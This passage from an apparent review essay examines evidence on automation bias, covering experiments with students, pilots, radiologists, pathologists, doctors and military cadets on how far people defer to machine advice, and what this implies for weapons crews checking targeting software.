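A reasonable operator may follow the machine even after checking the evidence and disagreeing with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator reviews 10,000 tracks that the machine has labelled as missiles. The labels are right 98% of the time, so 9,800 tracks are missiles and 200 are friendly aircraft. The operator misjudges one track in ten, independently of the machine's errors. The operator will doubt 980 of the correct labels and 180 of the wrong ones.

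| Operator's policy | Correct decisions | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every label | 9,800 | 200 | 0 |
| Refuse whenever in doubt | 9,000 | 20 | 980 |

Only 180 of the operator's 1,160 doubts, or about 16%, are justified, so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should approve every label. But that lets all the machine's mistakes through, so the operator no longer acts as a check, despite still forming an independent opinion.

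Acting on every doubt prevents 180 wrongful shots but leaves 980 missiles unengaged, so the commander should want this only if a wrongful shot is more than about 5.4 times as bad as an unengaged missile. An operator who can tell strong doubts from weak ones could do better by acting only on the strong ones. Neither calculation supports blaming the operator for laziness.

Jovchevski and colleagues nevertheless think that some deference is wrong. They call automation bias "weak" when people follow a machine without consulting evidence within their reach, and "strong" when people follow it despite having seen contrary evidence. They argue that weak bias can amount to negligence, and that strong bias interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when much is at stake. They accept that deference can be rational where a machine reliably and significantly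 outperforms people at a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time, if at all.

They also consider the objection that someone with little confidence in their own judgement is rational, not biased, to defer to a machine with a good record. They reply that trust is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do, however confident the user is. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few gig workers, yet accepts the rating because the system is usually accurate.

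Unlike the operator in the invented example, the loan officer has a specific reason to think the machine gets this case wrong. That makes it a good example of unjustified deference, but it doesn't show that people are biased whenever they give up a contrary opinion. One wrong outcome doesn't prove bias either, because even the best available policy will sometimes produce one.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues offers Jovchevski and colleagues stronger evidence. Participants saw another player's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice to cooperate carried an AI label. Advice that the experimenters attributed to a human expert had no significant effect, so these participants seem to have been responding to the AI label.

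A weapon's safety depends more on whether its crew defers to the machine than on whether the crew is to blame for deferring. A crew that defers for good reasons repeats the machine's mistakes just as surely as a careless one. The moral argument matters more when a military decides what to ask of its crews. If commanders want independent judgement, they can't reward operators only for how often they are right.

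### Human judges of AI answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in experiments where people judged answers from language models with more knowledge than they had. A judge who expects a model to be right may favour evidence for its answer, a form of confirmation bias.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They recorded their own answer, questioned an OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The experimenters told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

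The participants were right 55% of the time on their own. After questioning the chatbot they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's initial answers. They showed some discernment, because the odds they assigned to the model's answer rose on average about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

Even so, participants correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, and in 20 of those 72 cases the chatbot had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. Person and model were therefore wrong together about 2.2 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may have occurred because the same questions were hard for both,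 but Recchia and colleagues don't report how people working alone did on the questions the model got wrong, so we can't tell how much.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's initial answer and did better when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In the second study, people could research a model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Requiring an operator to consult another source may therefore not make the check independent if the operator looks for support for the machine's answer or interprets what they find in light of it.

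Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a chatbot together had outperformed either alone. They found that people's own knowledge probably accounted for part of the gain, since participants could answer what they knew and leave the rest to the model. This works only while people know things the model doesn't. Consistent with this explanation, Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 review of 106 experiments that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

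The first study used a chatbot from early 2023, and current models are far more capable. People judging a current model would have fewer mistakes to find and would be less able to spot them from their own knowledge. Deferring to the model is therefore a more sensible way to get answers right, but this doesn't show that people catch the remaining mistakes more often.

### What students and low stakes leave unproved

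Most of the figures above come from people with little training and nothing serious to lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit after two five-minute practice runs. A soldier might check more carefully for fear of killing an ally, or defer more readily for fear of letting a missile through. Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect from telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus, but this is weak evidence about stakes because the sum was small and depended on whether an AI imitating the participants' questioning became more accurate.

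The objection applies less to the pilots, who were professionals trained to cross-check their instruments. But they too were in a simulator, where an unnecessary engine shutdown harms nobody. Their behaviour is evidence that expertise alone doesn't remove deference to automated aids, but it doesn't show that they would defer as often in a real aircraft.

The experimenters also planted far more errors than a good system should make in service. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and even the better version of Parasuraman's software missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance when an aid was more than 99% reliable, but they did not test such an aid. Since frequent errors can keep people wary, the laboratory results may understate how often operators miss errors in service.

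In another respect those rates may be too high, because the students had no personal stake in the outcome and many may not have bothered to check the aid's directives. But when the aid was wrong, an instrument that the experimenters had declared infallible showed the right answer on the same screen. A radar crew often has only ambiguous returns from the same sensors that misled the software, and these experiments can't show how much a crew would defer to the software in that situation.

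## Experiments with doctors who use computer advice

Doctors who read medical images have more in common with a weapons crew than students do. They are trained, they do the same task every day, and their mistakes can kill someone. A biopsy or later scan usually shows whether a reading was correct. Researchers can also have doctors read the same images without the computer, which provides a control group that military studies often lack.

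*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that doctors and AI would catch each other's errors, and notes that recent studies cast doubt on this.

### Cancers the computer left unmarked

R2 ImageChecker, the marking program that Strigini and colleagues modelled, was an early aid for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the aid. The trial's analysts found that it had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for tests.

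The aid had missed only about 15 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers responded to its misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed. Twenty readers from the trial used the aid and recalled 52% of the cancers. Because this result was so low, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the aid.

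| Cancers in the set | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Aid marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Aid marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers the aid missed were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it. Readers without the aid therefore missed 46% of these cancers, compared with 10% of the cancers the aid had marked. This difference of 36 percentage points arose because the cancers the aid missed were also harder for readers to detect. Readers with the aid missed 67% of these unmarked cancers, another 21 points.

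Deference may not account for all 21 points. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, which its errors can't explain. This nine-point difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the first group was somewhat weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone.

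The effect was much smaller in the original trial, which avoids this problem because the same readers saw every case with and without the aid. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) found that, of the cancers the aid missed, readers missed 57% when working alone and 59% when using the aid. The coincident-failure ratio was about 2.3 without the aid and 2.5 with it, so almost all the dependence came from cases that were hard for both the readers and the aid.

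The aid had some influence in the trial. When a reader's decisions with and without the aid differed on a cancer, the aided decision was more often better if the aid had marked the cancer (147 times against 113) and more often worse if it hadn't (89 against 73). The effect may have been larger in the later experiment partly because it included more cancers with no marks at all. The aid put about two marks on an average case, most of them false, so a film without any was reassuring. The researchers who watched readers at work saw some of them treat a missing mark as evidence against recall, although the readers had been told to use the marks only to direct their attention.

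### Which reviewers lose most

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to see whether the average effect of zero hid opposite effects on different readers. They scored each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, using the readings made without the aid.

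The computer aid raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers. Among the six most discriminating readers, it lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 26 points.

Working alone, the top six had found 40% of the hard cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers and 27% for the aid. A loss of 14.5 points lowers the top six to about 26%, roughly the same as the aid. Before that loss, they were the reviewers most likely to notice a cancer that everyone else had missed. A group of reviewers can keep the same average accuracy while the few members whose judgement differed usefully from the machine's lose that advantage.

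The evidence for this is weak. Povyakalo and colleagues decided how to group the readers and the cancers after seeing the results, and people picked for their high scores tend to score lower the next time by chance alone. They thought this effect was unlikely to explain the result, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. But the correlation was close to significant, and six readers is a very small sample.

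A more recent study also found that AI narrows the differences between readers. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists, which is good for patients. But the two groups will miss the same cancers if both stop looking where the AI has marked nothing, though equal detection rates don't show that this is happening now.

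### Wrong advice and experience

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from bad advice (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

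| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so the table can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) included unaided readings. Inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 63% of unaided readings, but in only 23% when AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. For very experienced doctors, the share was 63% in both conditions, though each group made only 30 readings per condition.

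This seems to conflict with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that the best readers' performance fell most. The type of error may explain the difference. An expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but when the computer fails to mark something, the expert has no particular place to look.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with current software. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed them fixing their gaze on these cases slightly less often. They cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when working alone.

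AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram the AI marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they worked without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks, so they did not simply copy the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If AI made these readers less willing to recall anyone, some of the fall in detection came from that general reluctance rather than from trust in the AI's assessment of each case. All the readers did the sessions in the same order, which may also have affected the results.

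### Anchoring in pathology

A reviewer who sees a machine's estimate can shift their own towards it without adopting it, an effect called anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The final estimates fell roughly midway between the experts' first estimates and the AI's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively in a statistical model.

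On average, the estimates moved closer to the truth, as one would expect from averaging two imperfect estimates. But the percentage of tumour cells matters clinically mainly because some genetic tests need at least 25%. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the expert followed the AI from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong one, compared with 29 in which the expert followed it to the correct side. A weapon's crew faces the same difficulty because it must turn a matter of degree into a decision to fire or hold.

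Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. The denominator includes all the judgements for which the AI was right, so experts must have adopted more than 7% of the AI's errors. However, some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks without any advice, so the AI may not have caused all 38 cases.

The experts had only ten seconds for half the images. Under this time pressure, they crossed to the wrong side just as often as they did without a time limit, but when they did, their estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19. The weight they gave the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but also means they make less use of it when it is right.

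### More accurate together, worse at catching the machine

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support is a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). For half of the women, AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them should read each mammogram, according to Lund University. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

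HealthDay (2026) reports that cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Anyone who claims that automation bias cancels out the benefit of AI has to explain these results, which come from real patients and ordinary working conditions.

Readers can detect more cancers overall with AI even if they catch fewer of the ones it misses. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points when the AI doesn't mark them, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Readers then miss an extra 3.2 cancers in every hundred. They make up for this if the AI's marks raise their detection of the other 90% by 3.6 points, and any larger gain leaves them better off. If the AI misses only 5%, the gain needed falls to 1.7 points. A decline in human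 checking therefore shows less in the overall results as the machine becomes more accurate.

Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This shift in attention can help when the cancer is in a flagged area and hurt when it is elsewhere.

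In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists judged mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610, because they recalled far fewer healthy women for further tests. But they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found only 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23.

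A human reviewer may also improve an AI's decisions less than another human's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI first readers found 83.6% of cancers and radiologist first readers found 84.3%. After a second radiologist made the final decision, the shares were 85.2% with an AI first reader and 90.7% with a human one. The second radiologists might have deferred to the AI, or they and the AI might have found more of the same cancers hard to detect than two radiologists would.

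### Advice from language models

In some trials with language models, doctors used the advice too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Those doctors evidently left good advice unused, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

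*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomized trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors and the chatbot mostly agreed. The comparison also did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong.

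*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals used an unspecified kind of AI support. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help. Whether doctors resist wrong AI advice can therefore vary between settings.

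### Loss of unaided skill

If regular use of AI erodes doctors' skill at judging alone, even those who never defer to it can become a weaker check on its errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

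This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it also makes deference harder to measure. When testers compare crews with and without a machine's label, the crews without it would also have lost skill through months of working with the machine. This would shrink the gap between the groups and make crews seem to defer less than they do. Hiding the label until the crew has decided would not restore the lost skill.

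### From the clinic to the weapons crew

Weapons crews would probably show effects in the same direction, since experienced professionals showed them in their own line of work, but the size of the effects would probably differ because crews work under different conditions.

One difference is how common the cases to be caught are. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes rarer. In ordinary screening, the original readers of the cases used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading a list that was half cancers, found 81% without AI but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. For a crew under missile attack, the rare case is a friendly aircraft among many genuine missiles. If crews behave like screening readers, they will be most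 likely to miss it when nearly every label they see is correct.

A weapons crew may also have less time than a radiologist to check the machine's advice. A radiologist can usually look again, ask a colleague or recall the patient for tests, and an unnecessary recall does limited harm. A crew may have only seconds, and it cannot undo a decision to fire or hold fire. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, a ten-second limit led participants to give the machine's estimate more weight, even though nobody's life depended on the answer.

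Radiologists can learn from biopsies which of their recalls were justified, though they may hear about a missed cancer only years later, if at all. Even with this feedback, they can be slow to notice that an aid has got worse. In Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. A crew that fires rarely, or never learns what it hit, has even less chance of noticing that its software has begun to fail.

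Finally, weapons crews face an enemy who may try to deceive them, while doctors looking for tumours do not. An enemy who learns which radar returns the software mislabels can produce them on purpose, and can choose the ones that would also fool a person. The software and the crews would then share more difficult cases than any test on ordinary cases has measured, and the crews' mistakes would cluster at the moment the enemy chose.

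## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and simulated targeting

Few experiments have tested deference to machines on military targeting tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Some participants gave up correct judgements because a machine disagreed with them. Others trusted the machine less than a human analyst, or largely ignored it. The conflict comes partly from what the experimenters counted as deference or aversion, and probably also from how well participants could judge the target themselves.

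### Earlier simulations

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people choose which friendly units should attack which enemy targets. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When an aid was fairly reliable, its mistakes lowered accuracy more if it recommended an action than if it only organised the information. With less reliable aids, mistakes by both kinds lowered accuracy. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people find a usually correct recommendation harder to resist than a usually correct display.

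In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), more than 500 people with no military role saw a rapid series of images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases, which made their final answers much less accurate than their first ones.

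These participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory of an image, and they didn't know that the advice was random. The experiment shows that people can defer heavily to a robot even when deciding whether to kill, at least in a simulation. It can't show how a trained operator with a live picture of the target would behave.

### An aircraft task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to compare the wings and tail with a guide, then practised on five aircraft with no time limit and feedback after each. In the test, they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. The experimenters partly obscured each aircraft in the easier rounds and completely hid one of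 its identifying features in the harder ones.

In about eight rounds in nine, a supposed teammate gave an opinion after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then keep or change that answer. In the other rounds, the teammate gave no opinion and the first answer stood. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

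Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the teammate had extensive training, but more often for the AI when the teammate was still in testing. In a statistical model, people with the least background in AI, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched in 20% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI, which fades as they learn more.

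However, the study's main measure counts every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so the curve shows who takes advice but not who takes bad advice. One further analysis separates corrections from new mistakes. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

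Many participants could hardly do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting a second opinion, and participants who got every practice aircraft right switched on the AI's advice less often (18%) than those who got none right (over 25%). Horowitz and Kahn thought members of the public could substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task, but a later experiment with cadets gives a reason to doubt this.

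### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%.

The researchers measured deference using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the guide. In their main result, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators appear to include trials in which the advice was right, so both figures understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it.

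| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled rate where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The totals in the table are close to those expected from the design. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI should have given them advice, right or wrong, in four of every nine. That makes about 524 trials, compared with 516 in the table. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, compared with 1,592. About half of these trials should have had wrong advice, so cadets followed wrong advice in roughly 20 of 258 trials, or 8%, and civilians in roughly 143 of 796, or 18%. These estimates nearly match the modelled rates, which the researchers obtained from wrong-advice trials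 alone.

The 8% and 18% figures understate how often wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, because they include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer the AI endorsed. If first answers were as accurate as those in practice, cadets abandoned about 10% of their correct answers after wrong advice and civilians about 35%. The true rates may differ because practice had no time limit, but on this measure the gap between the groups is wider than in the published percentages.

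The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up nearly nine-tenths of those trials. But a cadet can reject correct advice only by keeping a wrong first answer. Guessing would have produced only about 129 wrong first answers in those trials, and the cadets did much better than guessing. The 229 cases must therefore include many in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

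The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers. They still conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures don't support this. A fair measure of aversion would use only trials where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Without a figure for those trials, the experiment gives no usable rate of aversion among cadets.

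There is better evidence that cadets deferred less than civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but accept that they can't prove it. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than people, whereas civilians tended to agree.

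A simpler explanation is that the cadets could recognise the aircraft and many of the civilians couldn't. Adjusting for practice scores only partly deals with this, because five practice rounds are a crude test of ability. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and they came from nine countries rather than one military academy. The modelled rate of 8.3% is also uncertain, with a margin from 4.4% to 12.1%, because cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 cases.

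Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%), but nearly twice as often when the teammate was described as extensively trained (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). (The paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate about twice as high as these, with no reason for the difference.) The researchers see the effect of the training description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the teammate described as well trained was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were responding to an assurance about the teammate, not to its performance. Military testing should make such assurances more informative in service, but every crew with the same software would hear the same assurance.

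Like the clinical studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis first, both aircraft experiments may understate how much people defer when they see the machine's answer first. Participants also saw a reminder of their own answer before making the final choice, which may have reduced deference further. The experiments could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

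### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The main evidence for aversion among military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

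*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if they expected heavy civilian casualties or other collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The experimenters found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations, but thinks it shows the need to test a danger that many legal and ethical scholars take for granted.

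This is a fair criticism of scholars who assume that soldiers will defer. But the experiment, as its author and abstract describe it, compared sources of information. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which seems to describe the same project, is also about whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI than to human assessments. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions testing how participants responded to wrong recommendations.

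Soldiers can prefer human intelligence and still be a poor check on a machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approve 80% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 70% of those recommended by software. If they approve the software's right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, they approve 70% of the wrong ones.

A lower approval rate also doesn't establish algorithm aversion, because refusing a strike that would kill many civilians may be the better decision. Showing aversion would require evidence that soldiers refused strikes they should have approved, or that they approved a justified strike when a human recommended it but refused the same strike when a machine did. The results suggest the second, if the scenarios included justified strikes, but they don't suggest that soldiers were any better at recognising unjustified ones.

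The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to judge whether explanations help. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The extra detail would help if it exposed mistakes, but it could also make wrong recommendations more persuasive. That may have happened when Recchia and colleagues' participants researched a chatbot's wrong answers and grew more confident in them. A rise in approvals could reflect either effect.

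Shereshevsky also argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in targeting. The behavior of Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who reversed most of their answers before deciding whether to kill, does not fit this view well. High stakes may make people more cautious about a strike without making them more willing to disagree with the machine about who is in the picture.

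### Australian cadets and labelled video

An Australian experiment tested wrong advice more directly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or passed the gunner's colleagues, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. The cadets aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run out.

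A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none. The labels resembled those from software that identifies objects in video. This design is close to the three-arm test needed to separate errors caused by deference to the labels from errors caused by difficult clips. Unlike the participants in the aircraft experiments, the cadets did not record an answer before seeing the label.

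In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the objects had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second round with 27 other cadets. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
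| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to one of its two series of clips, but they average to its totals for both series together.)

In clear footage, wrong labels added about two percentage points to the cadets' error rate. In blurred footage, cadets did better with wrong labels than with none, presumably by chance. With about 216 clear-footage decisions for each kind of label, chance alone could shift the difference by roughly eight points either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out modest deference, but it is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the aneurysm study, in which a false mark cut inexperienced doctors' correct readings by 40 points.

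The labels may still have influenced how cadets felt about their choices. In questionnaires after each clip, they said a wrong label had hurt their decision in 34% of cases with clear footage and 45% with blurred footage. They said a wrong label had helped in about a fifth of cases. The researchers think this probably happened when the cadets had already misread the scene and the label matched their mistaken reading.

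These cadets had good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* that the briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate. Half of the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the software once they had noticed a mistake. In a choice between a weapon and a harmless object, a label that is wrong half the time gives the gunner no information, so the cadets were right to ignore it. The result therefore doesn't show that cadets would ignore a system that was almost always accurate.

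Twenty seconds was also a long time for a simple scene with one stranger, and some cadets complained that they felt no urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that the labels might have influenced cadets more in a faster, more crowded scene. They recommend further tests with several moving people, less time and an AI that is about 80% accurate.

### What could explain the different results

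The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| Experiment | Participants | Answer before advice | Time to judge | Machine's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 people | No | Seconds | In a minority of cases |
| Holbrook and colleagues | More than 500 civilians | Yes | Brief view of each image | Opinions given at random |
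| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes | 7 or 10 seconds | About half of advice |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | 7 or 10 seconds | About half of advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Not stated in abstract | Not stated in abstract | None mentioned in abstract |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | No | About 20 seconds | Half of labels |

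Recording an answer first may reduce deference, but it can't explain the pattern by itself. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study usually abandoned the answer they had recorded when the robot disagreed, while the Australian cadets paid little attention to the labels even though they hadn't recorded an answer first.

The quality of people's own evidence fits the results better. Those who deferred most had to rely on a brief memory or, like many of the civilians in the aircraft task, could barely tell the aircraft apart. The West Point cadets knew what to look for, and the Australian cadets could watch the object for most of a clip. This would also explain why soldiers and civilians seem to differ, without assuming that soldiers are naturally less inclined to defer to machines.

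But this can't be the whole explanation. Blurring the Australian footage made the cadets less accurate without making them follow the labels, although the second round was small. In earlier simulator experiments, nearly all the airline pilots shut down the engine after a false fire warning, even though their instruments contradicted it. Those pilots were used to warning systems that worked, whereas the Australian cadets had just watched the software fail.

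A system's record may therefore matter as much as the operator's view. In the Australian and aircraft experiments, the machine was wrong about as often as it was right, which would be disastrous for a weapon in service. As in the older laboratory studies, such frequent errors may have kept participants warier than a crew in service would be. Rovira and colleagues' finding about reliable recommendations is consistent with this. None of the newer studies tested soldiers with an aid that they had come to trust over months and that then failed.

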